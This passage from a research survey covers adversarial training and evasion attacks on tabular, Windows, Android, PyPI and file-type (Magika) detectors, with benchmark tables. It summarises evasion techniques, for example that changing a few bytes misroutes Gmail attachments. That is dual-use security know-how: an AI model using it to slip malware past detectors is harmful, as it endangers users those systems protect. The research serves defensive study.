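TabTransformer's gain of 48 points came with about two extra false alarms per 100 benign addresses. STG and TabNet have the best robust accuracy, but the hardened STG wrongly flags more than one benign address in five, and the hardened TabNet flags more than half. Some of their robustness may come simply from flagging more addresses, as would happen with a lower alarm threshold. Separating this effect from other sources of robustness would require setting every network's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, as Zaro did with intrusion detectors.

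TabTransformer's 56.7% also fell to 41.5% when the 2023 experiments quadrupled the number of queries, much as RLN's robust accuracy did.

The training budget may help explain why phishing networks gained less protection than VIME did on botnet traffic. In 2023, the budget was 4/255 (about 0.016), a standard limit for images that usually applies to each feature separately. If it did here, and the features ranged from 0 to 1, the largest possible change across the 63 phishing features had an $L_2$ length of about 0.12, a quarter of the test budget of 0.5. Across the 756 botnet features, the maximum would be 0.43, close to the test budget. The test attack on phishing could therefore go well outside the region that training covered.

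The hardened phishing networks did much better against attackers who couldn't access them. In the 2023 experiments, attacks transferred from a substitute network worked against undefended phishing networks even when the attacker had only data similar to their training data. Simonetto and colleagues report that adversarial training removed this weakness. On botnet traffic, even the undefended networks withstood transferred attacks.

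### Training collapse and the leaderboard

Adversarial training reduced TabNet's detection rate on unaltered botnet examples from 96.0% to 0.2%. The model's overall accuracy was still 99.3% because almost all the traffic is benign. The reported figures imply that it flagged about two of the 55,000 test examples as botnet traffic, one of them correctly.

The paper doesn't explain this collapse. It investigates only one such case, in which credit-scoring networks collapsed when their training data included synthetic examples from a generator called WGAN. Simonetto and colleagues compared WGAN's examples with those from two generators that had caused no collapse. Statistical tests found no pattern specific to WGAN, and a classifier trained to distinguish WGAN's examples from those of one of the other two did no better than chance. They conclude that no obvious property of the synthetic data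 was responsible.

The collapsed TabNet still had an AUC of 97.8%, so most of the problem seems to be that its scores had shifted relative to the alarm threshold. The benchmark chose each network's settings to maximize AUC, which did not guard against such a shift. Resetting the threshold on validation data might restore much of the detection rate. The paper doesn't test this, and the detector with the new threshold might not be robust.

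Other networks failed in the opposite way. After training with synthetic data from the CTGAN generator, VIME labelled every botnet test example malicious, which gave it 100% robust accuracy but 0.7% overall accuracy.

TabularBench's public leaderboard ranks networks by robust accuracy. In a June 12, 2024 snapshot of the botnet results for STG, the top entry combined adversarial training with synthetic data and had 98.3% robust accuracy, but only one in 79 of its alarms was correct. An undefended STG with 95.3% robust accuracy ranked several places lower, although 98% of its alarms were correct. The leaderboard shows precision and overall accuracy in separate columns, which anyone choosing a detector needs to read first.

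### Why unconstrained attacks gave the wrong ranking

Simonetto and colleagues also ran the attack without telling it the rules. Under standard training, they found no relationship between a network's robustness to this attack and its robustness to the constrained one. The phishing results show how misleading the unconstrained test can be:

| Network | Training | Robust accuracy, rules ignored (%) | Robust accuracy, rules enforced (%) |
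|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | Standard | 90.1 | 10.8 |
| RLN | Adversarial | 56.6 | 56.2 |
| TabTransformer | Standard | 82.5 | 8.9 |
| TabTransformer | Adversarial | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| STG | Standard | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| STG | Adversarial | 90.3 | 90.0 |

Undefended RLN looks far more robust than undefended STG under attacks that ignore the domain constraints, but it is far less robust under attacks that satisfy them. Testing without constraints also makes adversarial training appear harmful to RLN, although the training prevented about half of the valid evasions.

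The attack with fewer restrictions succeeds less often because the scoring discards any evasion that breaks a rule. An undefended RLN is so easy to fool that the gradient attack probably succeeds at once with an impossible vector, and the genetic search never runs. Against the hardened RLN, the gradient attack usually fails, so the search runs, and many of the vectors it finds seem to satisfy the 14 phishing rules by chance. This explanation fits the 2023 results, in which CAPGD alone left the hardened RLN with 82.1% robust accuracy and MoEvA2 alone left it with 56.3%.

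On botnet traffic, the unconstrained attack never evaded the undefended TabNet, while the constrained attack evaded it every time. On the intensive-care data, however, the two measures were correlated, at 0.62 under standard training and 0.91 under adversarial training.

### What synthetic training data added

Adversarial training on images often benefits from extra synthetic data, so the benchmark tests whether the same is true for tabular data. Five generators learned the distribution of the training data and produced 100 synthetic examples for each real one. Cutmix, a simpler method, combines half the features of one example with half the features of another from the same class. This can break domain constraints, for instance by pairing a long hostname with a web address too short to contain it.

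During training, the program paired each batch of real examples with a synthetic batch of the same size. It used an attack to alter half of each batch and left the other half unchanged. All tests used real examples.

On the phishing data, the best generator raised the hardened TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 56.7% to 66.0%, but false positives rose by about two points. The hardened RLN improved from 56.2% to 66.1% with no increase in false positives. STG got worse with every kind of synthetic data, and Cutmix reduced its robust accuracy from 90.0% to 42.7%. Across the whole benchmark, however, Cutmix was the best choice in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and network.

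For TabNet, adding synthetic data from CTGAN to adversarial training cut the false-positive rate from 59% to 20%, while robust accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 89.9%. Synthetic data from another generator, TableGAN, gave 87.8% robust accuracy and 18% false positives without any adversarial training, so most of the benefit here seems to have come from the synthetic data.

Combining adversarial training with synthetic data also helped against larger changes. On the phishing dataset, the TabNet trained adversarially without synthetic data kept no robust accuracy at a budget of 5, while the best TabNet trained with both kept more than 40%.

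Botnet detectors had little room to improve. Adding CTGAN's data to RLN's adversarial training left robust accuracy at about 97%, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 90% to 33%. Botnet examples are so rare that even a small increase in the false positive rate can make false alarms outnumber true ones.

### Robust malware networks or a weak test

Without adversarial training, the malware networks detected 93% to 99% of unaltered malware and kept 93% to 97% robust accuracy under CAA, so they hardly needed a defence by the benchmark's measure. Simonetto and colleagues call them completely robust and leave them out of the experiments with synthetic data.

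The attack could make only very small changes, though. Many of the 24,222 features record whether a program imports a certain function. If these are coded as 0 and 1, changing one moves the vector by a distance of 1, twice the budget. The attack could then change only features with finer scales, such as the frequency of each byte value. If it spread its budget evenly over all the features, each would change by 0.003, and rounding the yes-or-no features would undo most of that change. The standard genetic search also tries 10,000 candidates per program, fewer than one for each feature, and a search of that length was already too short for the 756 botnet features.

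However, MoEvA2 often evaded the group's earlier random forest for malware at an even smaller budget, so it can find evasions in malware data. The neural networks may really be more robust to tiny changes, because a network's score usually changes more gradually than a forest's.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but robustness to tiny changes isn't what a malware detector mainly needs. The working programs that Dyrmishi and colleagues produced with AIMED differ from the originals in many features of the imported functions. They would fall well outside the benchmark's perturbation budget, so testing with CAA can't show how the neural networks would do against them.

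### Tabular foundation models

Newer models may not require training a separate network for each dataset. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFNv2 or TabICL is trained once on many tables. To classify a new example, it takes that example and a set of labelled examples from the user's data as input, much as a chatbot uses examples in a prompt.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that both models have poor robustness to evasion attacks, and describes itself as the first study of such attacks on them. Ordinary adversarial training changes a model's weights, which users of foundation models normally don't do, so the paper also studies defences that work through the labelled examples.

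Its summary of the earlier benchmark is too pessimistic. It says CAA showed that all deep tabular models are vulnerable, but CAA barely affected the malware networks, and two of the five undefended botnet networks, TabTransformer and STG, lost no accuracy.

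## Malware detectors trained on working program changes

A limit on how far a program's features can move from the original is a poor model of what malware authors do. The working programs that AIMED produced differed from the originals in hundreds of features, and many lay far outside the region that PGD searched. Training can instead start from a list of modifications that keep a program working, and use any altered program those modifications can produce, however far it is from the original.

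### Constraints that hold by construction

Let $C = \{c_1, \dots, c_N\}$ be the list. Each modification takes a working malicious program and returns another that still works and still does harm. Further modifications can follow, as long as they don't conflict with earlier ones. Let $R_C(x)$ be the set of feature vectors that an attacker can reach from a program with vector $x$ in a limited number of modifications. The training objective becomes

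$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x' \in R_C(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right].$$

This approach needs no projection, repair or penalty because the search stays within the set of valid vectors. The list encodes the rules of the domain, so errors in it can make the examples unrealistic.

The search is harder than in PGD. A gradient gives a direction for each feature, but the attacker must choose whole modifications, each of which may change several features. With 3,143 modifications, the number in one of the Android experiments below, there are more than $10^{28}$ ways to choose ten. Recent work therefore uses reinforcement learning. A program called an agent takes the current vector as input, picks a modification and receives a reward if the change helps evade the detector. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next modification.

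In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues studied adversarial training for Windows detectors that read a program's raw bytes. The attacks in that work also preserve the program's function, but the detectors below use other inputs, such as records of a program's behaviour or lists of its components.

### A commercial Windows detector

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened a machine-learning component of a commercial antivirus product. The component classifies reports of a program's behavior in a sandbox, including the files and registry keys (Windows settings) it used, the commands it ran and the system functions it looked up. The data contain 26,200 programs, about a third of them benign.

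The agent can add entries to any part of a report. It can also replace most existing entries, such as file names, but not system functions, since replacing those might break the program. It can't remove anything. If malware writes a file and then runs it, a new name for the file must appear in both places, so a modification changes every occurrence. This is a relation between features, like those in network traffic, but the modification enforces it.

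Training has 15 rounds. In each, the agent attacks the current detector, which then trains for one epoch on the original and altered reports. For the final test, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues train a new agent from scratch against the finished detector, using held-out programs, because the old agent would mostly repeat evasions the detector had already learned to detect.

The table gives the new agent's success rate, as a percentage, with up to 1,000 or 2,000 modifications per report. An average report has about 1,000 entries, so these limits are generous. One version of the detector separates malicious from benign programs, and the other identifies malware families.

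| Detector | Training | Success, 1,000 changes | Success, 2,000 changes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or benign | Standard | 73.8 | 80.2 | 99.0 |
| Malicious or benign | Gradient-based | 72.2 | 71.8 | 99.1 |
| Malicious or benign | Permitted modifications | 0.0 | 1.6 | 99.1 |
| Malware family | Standard | 100 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
| Malware family | Gradient-based | 99.5 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
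| Malware family | Permitted modifications | 0.0 | 0.5 | 98.8 |

Training on permitted modifications stopped almost every attack without reducing clean accuracy. Gradient-based training barely helped, with a largest gain of 8 points. Some of that gain may reflect how well each attacking agent learned, since a perfect attacker would never do worse with a larger limit.

The training also changed what the detector relied on. A tool that finds the entries behind each decision showed that system functions, the only entries the agent couldn't replace, had become the most important in the hardened family detector. Tong and colleagues had to identify the conserved features of PDF malware by experiment before training, but here the detector seems to have learned to rely on similar features without that step.

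The task was fairly easy, though, because all the malware came from three families. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues chose them because they behave maliciously even without a network connection. A detector that must recognize thousands of families may not reach 99% accuracy or resist attacks as well.

The agent also edited reports rather than programs. Running an altered program takes 150 seconds, so full training on real programs would have taken an estimated seven years, compared with 45 hours on reports. Manual checks on a few running programs showed that the modifications worked and preserved the malicious behaviour. This shortcut is reasonable for a defender, who only needs the right vectors, but a mistake in the rules would affect every example.

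### The argument against gradient-based training

*How to Train your Antivirus* gives several reasons why gradient-based training should fail here. A gradient step usually leads to a vector that no program could produce. Repairing the vector takes more computation and may undo the step's effect, as it did for the Carlini–Wagner examples on malicious domains. Reports can also be any length, and altered malware doesn't have to resemble the original, so there is no natural limit on how far a change should go. Training on impossible changes makes the detector robust to those changes, but this may not help against real ones and could even make the detector more vulnerable to them.

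Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that defenders should train on all the modifications a real attacker could use, and only those. The table supports "all" better than "only those", because gradient-based training was nearly useless against their agent but did no visible harm to robustness or clean accuracy. On botnet traffic, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that infeasible PGD examples protected the detector completely. The comparison also gives an advantage to training on permitted modifications, because the test agent used the same list.

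They also offer a theorem. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 if it evades the detector and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is

$$0 \cdot P(\text{detected}) + 1 \cdot P(\text{evades}) = P(\text{evades}).$$

If the best possible agent gets an average reward of $1 - p$, the detector resists evasion with probability $p$. This is true almost by definition, but the best possible agent is hard to find. Reinforcement learning may not find it, so a success rate of zero is strong evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

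### REPLICANT and Android malware

McFadden and colleagues, who developed *REPLICANT*, tested this kind of training on seven Android detectors. Their dataset contains 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. In the hardening experiments, each app is represented as a vector of 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a particular permission or calls a particular system function.

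The modifications add self-contained pieces of code from benign apps and leave the malicious code in place. They can change a feature from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so every altered vector satisfies $x' \ge x$ in each feature. All the attacks use the same list of modifications, so differences between them come from how the modifications are selected.

The detectors cover a wide range of designs:

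- a linear support vector machine (SVM)
- SecSVM, a linear detector that limits the size of each weight
- a random forest
- DeepDrebin, an ordinary neural network
- RAMDA, which compresses the features before classifying them
- HCC, which learns to place similar apps close together
- DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning

REPLICANT's agent learns on a substitute detector and then attacks the real one, seeing only its malicious or benign label for each altered app. Averaged over all combinations of substitute and target, it evaded undefended detectors 78.8% of the time within 20 queries. An agent that chose modifications at random succeeded 59.4% of the time, so much of the attack's strength comes from the modifications themselves. Limiting the weights, as SecSVM does, gave little protection. REPLICANT evaded SecSVM 98.2% of the time when the substitute was also a SecSVM, although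 evenly spread weights had made evasion much harder in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*.

For hardening, McFadden and colleagues use a white-box version of the agent, since a defender has full access to its own detector. If $s(x)$ is the detector's malicious score, the reward for each modification is

$$5\,[s(x_{\text{before}}) - s(x_{\text{after}})].$$

A modification that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7 gives the agent a reward of 1, so the agent gets useful feedback before it first fools the detector.

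Training has 15 rounds, each with a new agent. The program collects all the distinct evasive examples that the agent produces while learning, adds them to the training set and retrains the detector. With a fixed amount of training per agent, the number of new examples fell sharply after five rounds. McFadden and colleagues doubled the agent's training every five rounds, and the agents kept finding evasions. A defender who had stopped when the number fell could have wrongly concluded that the detector was robust, when the agents just needed more training.

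### Training with REPLICANT or with APG

For comparison, they ran the same procedure with APG, an attack by Pierazzi and colleagues that applies modifications in order, starting with those that should lower the malicious score most. They then tested every hardened detector against white-box versions of both attacks. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent.

| Detector | Trained with REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained with REPLICANT, attacked by APG | Trained with APG, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained with APG, attacked by APG |
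|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 9.8 | 10.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| SecSVM | 8.9 | 9.3 | 48.4 | 49.3 |
| Random forest | 1.9 | 3.7 | 77.4 | 7.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| RAMDA | 16.0 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 19.6 |
| HCC | 18.2 | 51.2 | 25.7 | 46.6 |
| DRMD | 7.6 | 8.8 | 86.4 | 12.2 |
| Mean | 9.9 | 16.3 | 62.4 | 35.6 |

On average, APG and REPLICANT each evaded detectors trained with REPLICANT less than 17% of the time. REPLICANT evaded detectors trained with APG 62.4% of the time, more than six times its rate against those trained with REPLICANT. Testing only with the attack used in training is therefore misleading. For example, APG evaded the random forest trained with APG 7.8% of the time, but REPLICANT evaded it 77.4% of the time.

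HCC was an important exception to the average results. After REPLICANT training, APG still evaded it 51.2% of the time, while REPLICANT evaded it 18.2% of the time. Against an attacker who chooses whichever attack works better, APG training was slightly better for HCC and DeepDrebin, and REPLICANT training was much better for the other five detectors.

McFadden and colleagues attribute the advantage to the variety of REPLICANT's examples. APG is deterministic and reuses a small group of modifications, so the detector learns about only a few ways to evade it. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it learns, including poor ones, and all the successful examples go into the detector's training set. This explanation fits the forest's results well, but the two attacks may also have supplied different numbers of examples, which could explain part of the gap.

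The test includes only malware that all the compared detectors caught before the attack, so it leaves out programs already close to evading one of them. The attacks work on vectors, using the known effect of each modification, and don't build and run an app for every example. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier attacks, including ones that transplant benign code, often produced apps that failed to build or stopped working properly. If some of REPLICANT's examples have the same problem, the success rates overstate the threat, and the detectors have trained on some changes that no attacker could use. For this reason, an Android competition discussed in *DeepTrust* (2025) has a separate track with real modified apps.

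### The cost in clean performance

The table gives each detector's F1 score on unaltered apps in the first month after training. A higher score is better.

| Detector | Standard training | Trained with REPLICANT | Trained with APG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 81.7 | 73.7 | 80.7 |
| SecSVM | 78.7 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.3 |
| RAMDA | 80.9 | 79.6 | 77.5 |
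| HCC | 82.3 | 81.7 | 77.6 |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| Mean | 80.4 | 74.8 | 77.3 |

REPLICANT training lowered clean performance by 5.6 points on average, but nearly all of the loss came from the two linear detectors and DRMD. The other four lost at most 1.5 points, and DeepDrebin improved slightly. The random forest did best overall. Both attacks succeeded least often against it, and its clean performance barely dropped.

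The linear detectors probably lose more because they give a feature the same weight whatever else an app contains. If attackers can add a feature that is common in benign apps, a linear detector can counter this only by reducing the feature's weight in every app, including benign ones. A forest or neural network can learn to ignore the feature in apps that show other signs of malware and still use it in the rest.

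The F1 scores don't show how many more benign apps the hardened detectors would flag.

Bostani and colleagues argue that earlier studies of adversarial training for malware examined factors such as the realism of the examples one at a time, or used weak tests, and so reached conclusions that don't generalize. Their framework, Rubik, varies several of these factors together. The Android results support their concern. A study that tested only SecSVM would have found that this training has a large downside, while one that tested only the random forest would have found almost none.

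### Modifications missing from the training

An attacker may find a modification that the defender never listed. To test this case, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors with only half of the listed modifications. They first attacked the detectors with that same half, then added another 10% of the full list at a time until the attacker could use every modification.

| Training attack | REPLICANT's success with the half used in training (%) | REPLICANT's success with the full list (%) |
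|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 8.7 | 91.3 |
| APG | 49.5 | 96.1 |

Most of the protection disappeared. REPLICANT training remained better than APG training throughout, but its lead shrank from about 41 points to 5. This is the method's most serious limitation, because attackers have a strong incentive to look for modifications the detector hasn't seen.

A linear detector shows how this can happen. Suppose a modification adds a set of features $A$ that the app didn't already have. The malicious score changes by

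$$\sum_{i \in A} w_i.$$

Training on this modification raises the sum until the added features no longer make the app look benign. It does not directly change the weights of features that only other modifications add. Suppose a malicious app scores 2 above the alarm threshold. Training has reduced the effect of every listed modification to zero, but two unlisted ones still lower the score by 1.5 each. Using both brings the score to 1 below the threshold, so the app evades detection.

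Masks have the same problem, including the one Erdemir and colleagues fitted to the attacks in their test. A list of modifications is more realistic than a mask, but its guarantee depends just as much on the list being complete.

One possible answer is to describe real apps instead of listing what an attacker might do. Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, learn domain constraints in feature space from Android apps and use them to make detectors more robust. For example, an app that sends text messages normally requests permission to do so, so an altered vector that includes the first feature should also include the second. Such constraints could cover a new modification if its effects resemble feature combinations found in ordinary apps. But they can be too strict or too loose, as Sheatsley's learned rules for network traffic were, and a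 vector that satisfies them may still not correspond to any working app.

*More Is Never Less* (2026) instead proposes a monotone Android detector, in which adding something to an app can never make it look more benign. The modifications in the REPLICANT experiments only add features, so they couldn't evade such a detector, whether or not anyone had listed them. The monotonic trees for PDF malware worked the same way, but they raised more false alarms and had little proven robustness to deletions. A monotone Android detector would also be vulnerable to attacks that hide or remove features.

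### Keeping detectors up to date

Android detectors also get worse without any attack, because both malware and benign apps change. On average, the undefended detectors trained on data from 2021 missed 63.8% of malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. The attack success rates above count only malware that the detectors still catch, and that share shrinks each year.

Hardening slows this decline a little. The F1 score averaged over three years was 26.7 after standard training and 29.5 after REPLICANT training, which is still far too low for practical use. The altered examples may have taught the detectors to recognize some later variants.

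Active learning helps much more. Each month, the detector selects the 400 apps with the least certain predictions, an expert labels them, and the detector trains on them. McFadden and colleagues propose robust active learning, which also runs one round of REPLICANT on the month's malware and adds the resulting evasions to the update. The table gives averages over three years.

| Method | F1 on unaltered apps | White-box attack success (%) | Black-box attack success (%) |
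|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening or updates | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Active learning only | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Hardening only | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hardening, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Ordinary updates gradually undid the hardening, raising attack success from 0.1% to 19.4%. The new training apps contained no altered malware, so the detector could start relying on easily added features again. Including altered malware in each update prevented this and lowered F1 by less than one point compared with ordinary active learning.

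However, these attack success rates are probably much too low, because the attacks use fixed policies from the original training period that don't adapt to the hardened or updated detectors. In the earlier test, a new white-box agent evaded the hardened detectors 9.9% of the time, about a hundred times the 0.1% in this table. The 0.6% rate for robust active learning shows that the updates preserve resistance to an old attacker, but an agent trained against the updated detector, or one with new modifications, might do far better.

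### Monthly updates on Windows

Li and colleagues, who hardened Windows detectors against PGD and MalGuise, also studied change over time, using malware from March to December 2024. For each monthly update, they trained on a fixed set of older programs plus recent ones, then tested on the following month's malware. Each month, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. The network learned similar representations for old and new programs, so that its training on old malware would still apply.

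Training against either attack gave no reliable protection against the other, and robustness to PGD depended heavily on the perturbation budget. Against the best detector trained at a budget of 2 brightness levels, PGD evaded detection 3.2% of the time at that budget but 75.9% of the time at a budget of 8. Training at a budget of 8 cut the evasion rate at that budget to 12.1%, but the resulting detector caught 57.5% of unaltered malware, compared with 70.3% for the undefended detector.

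Altering the older training programs helped more against PGD than against MalGuise. When PGD altered only the recent programs during training, it still evaded the small-budget detector 28.6% of the time. Altering the older programs too reduced this to 3.2%. Against MalGuise, altering only the recent malware gave most of the protection, and altering the older malware mainly harmed detection. Li and colleagues suggest that PGD makes similar changes to different programs, while MalGuise's changes are specific to each one.

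In both the recent malware test and the Android experiment, updating the detector with altered versions of new malware improved robustness with little loss of clean performance. The Windows evidence is weaker because MalGuise rarely evaded even the undefended detector, and its success rate varied widely from month to month. The low rate seems to come from the detector, since MalGuise evaded a different network that reads raw bytes over 90% of the time on the same malware.

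To protect against both PGD and MalGuise, Li and colleagues suggest that future work could run a detector trained against each and raise an alarm if either one does. An attacker would then have to fool both detectors with the same program. But the pair could also raise more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of benign programs, together they would flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they made the same mistakes.

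## False alarms and accuracy in a competition and a deployed system

A false-positive rate of 1% or 2% can produce more false alarms than correct ones, because detectors examine far more benign inputs than malicious ones. Suppose a service scans a million benign files and 1,000 malicious ones a day, and its detector catches 95% of the malware. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 1,000 false alarms alongside 950 correct ones. At 1%, it raises 10,000 false alarms, and only 9% of all its alarms are correct. If an analyst needs five minutes to check an alarm, the false ones take 83 hours of work a day at the lower rate and 833 at the higher one.

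In general, let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct, known as precision, is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The problem is hard to see on a balanced test set. Raising $f$ from 0.1% to 1% lowers accuracy on such a set by only 0.45 points, and precision is still 99%. That loss could be mistaken for noise, but in the example the same change in $f$ adds 9,000 false alarms a day. Neither the AUC losses on botnet traffic nor the F1 losses from REPLICANT training show such an increase.

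### A package detector on live data

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested a hardened detector on both a nearly balanced benchmark and live data from PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. PyPI started a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and ended it two years later because it produced too many false positives.

The benchmark has 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign packages. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the undefended detector, a set of boosted decision trees, caught 95.3% of the malicious ones. Montaruli and colleagues then ran it on 122,398 releases that appeared on PyPI over 80 days. At the same false-positive rate, it caught 242 of 354 malicious releases and raised 1,210 false alarms, so one alarm in six was correct. Precision fell mostly because malware was much rarer among these releases than in the benchmark. Even if the detector had caught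 95% of the malicious releases, only 22% of its alarms would have been correct.

To harden the detector, a program rewrote malicious packages so that they kept their function but the detector was less likely to flag them. Adding some of these rewritten packages to the training set raised detection of newly altered benchmark packages from 24.3% to 86.8%, with no loss on unaltered ones.

On the live data, the detector caught 246 malicious releases when its training set included a fifth of the altered packages, but only 146 when it included all of them. The 246 were four more than before hardening, with the same number of false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues chose the one-fifth share from these same results, so the gain of four is weak evidence. However, after both detectors had also trained on this live data, the hardened one caught 180 of 216 malicious releases in a later stream, and the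 unhardened one caught 167.

They then set the hardened detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1% for PyPI's maintainers. Over 37 days, it raised about two false alarms a day and found about 2.5 malicious releases a day, or roughly 92 of the 216. That was about half as many as it caught at 1%. A company that monitored only the 1,596 packages it used could tolerate a rate of 10%, which produced just 1.24 false alarms a day.

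### Android detectors under a false-positive limit

A 2025 competition for Android malware detectors required entries to have a low false-positive rate. The European project ELSA (European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI) held the competition at SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The organisers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, wanted to evaluate machine-learning methods as a first line of defence against malware.

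The training data contained 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The evasion tests used 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. An entry could flag at most 50 of the benign apps, or 1%. Its rank then depended on the share of malicious apps it still detected after an attack changed up to 100 features.

In one track of the competition, the attack altered feature vectors, and in another it altered the apps themselves. Both attacks were genetic searches guided by the detector's score. The feature-space attack could add features but remove only certain types. The attack on apps first tried each possible change and discarded any that corrupted the app or stopped it from building. A third track measured how well detectors aged without an attack. According to ELLIS's announcement, *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, participants ran the evaluation code themselves and submitted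 the results.

DeepTrust, which won the feature-space track, was the only entry in the reported results to use adversarial training. The two baselines are DREBIN, a linear support vector machine, and SecSVM, the weight-limited detector from the REPLICANT experiments. SVM-CB limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT is a neural network that learns from new data in stages and tries to preserve its earlier correct predictions.

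The table gives the results that *DeepTrust* reports, in percent. The last two rows show DeepTrust's component networks on their own, which were not entered in the competition.

| Detector | Adversarial training | False positives | Detected, unaltered | 25 features changed | 50 changed | 100 changed | Altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | Yes | 0.98 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
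| SecSVM | No | 0.44 | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| SVM-CB | No | 0.82 | 75.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| C-PCT | No | 0.40 | 59.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| DREBIN | No | 0.36 | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Weakly trained network | Yes | 0.44 | 75.5 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 | not reported |
| Strongly trained network | Yes | 1.70 | 80.2 | 47.0 | 26.6 | 12.4 | not reported |

After 100 feature changes, DeepTrust detected almost four times as much malware as SecSVM, but it still missed about three quarters of the apps it had caught before the attack.

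DeepTrust did far better on altered apps, where it missed only eight more than it had without an attack. C-PCT had the best official result in that track because DeepTrust was not an official entry. The attack defeated DREBIN almost completely, so its failure against DeepTrust is good evidence that DeepTrust is robust to these particular changes. The ranking of the other detectors also depended on the track. C-PCT was nearly useless after 100 changes to its feature vectors but detected three times as many altered apps as SecSVM.

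### How DeepTrust stayed below the limit

DeepTrust combines two networks with the same architecture. During adversarial training, the attack could change up to 100 features for the strong network and up to 75 for the weak one. Training used each batch ten times for the strong network and twice for the weak one, updating the altered examples and the network on each pass. The strong network also learned from softened labels, which mixed the true label with a random forest's prediction.

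DeepTrust flags an app if the strong network's malicious score is at least 0.78 or the weak network's is at least 0.5. Otherwise, if the strong network's score is at least 0.5, an anomaly detector determines whether to accept that network's classification.

This arrangement was necessary because the strong network wrongly flagged 85 of the 5,000 benign apps, which would have disqualified it. DeepTrust flagged 49, one below the limit. With a sample of this size, its underlying false-positive rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 1.3%, so it might have been disqualified too on another set of benign apps.

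The ranking also favoured DeepTrust somewhat because it did not count differences in false positives below 1%. SecSVM flagged only 22 benign apps, and a lower alarm threshold would have let it catch more malware, both altered and unaltered. The weakly trained network had the same false-positive rate as SecSVM and did slightly better than it after 25 changes, but slightly worse after 50 or 100. At that rate, weak adversarial training had no clear advantage over limiting the weights of a linear classifier.

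A separate experiment on a smaller network shows the same trade-off. Adversarial training with up to 75 feature changes raised detection of malware with 25 changes from 15.3% to 31.4%, and of unaltered malware from 75.4% to 81.4%. *DeepTrust* describes this as an improvement with no performance degradation, but false positives rose from 19 to 53, so some of the gain probably came from flagging more apps of every kind. Heavier training, with ten passes per batch and 75 or more feature changes, could instead reduce detection of unaltered malware to below 50%, a similar but less severe drop than TabNet's on botnet traffic.

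Some of DeepTrust's lead over its strong component may come from making the attacker's search harder. DeepTrust outputs only the score of whichever network decides the case, so the attack can't follow both scores at once. *DeepTrust* presents this unpredictability as an advantage, but an attacker who knew the design could train copies of both networks and look for changes that fool both. The competition did not test such an attack, so DeepTrust's 19.9% may be too high, as the early results for XOR features were.

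DeepTrust came second in the track on ageing, with an F1-based score of 0.78 compared with DREBIN's 0.79, so its extra false alarms did little harm by that measure. Detectors that avoid adversarial training can also lose accuracy. *More Is Never Less* reports that an earlier monotone detector lost about 13% of its detection rate.

### File types in Gmail

Magika is a neural network that Google uses to identify file types. In Gmail, it helps decide which scanner should check an attachment, so a PDF goes to a scanner for PDF malware. It does not judge whether a file is malicious. An attacker who makes it mistake one type for another can send malware to a scanner that isn't designed to detect it. Google released Magika as open source, and the paper that introduced it, *Magika* (2024), warned that making it resist deliberate evasion would need significant further work.

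*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) tested how easily such an attack could succeed. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, and Gmail used the same model Google had published. The attack used gradients to choose a few bytes to change in parts of the file that don't affect how it works. Across seven common formats, changing at most 13 bytes made Magika misclassify files 90% of the time. With Google's permission, the researchers also sent an altered malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account.

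They then looked for a defence in which Google would keep its production model private, leaving attackers to rely on transfer from substitute models.

In their version of adversarial training, the perturbation size $k$ is the largest number of bytes that the training attack may change in a file. They trained private models with $k = 5$, 10 and 15 on both the original and the altered files. The attack produced new examples for every batch, but always against the published model, so the method is closer to adversarial retraining.

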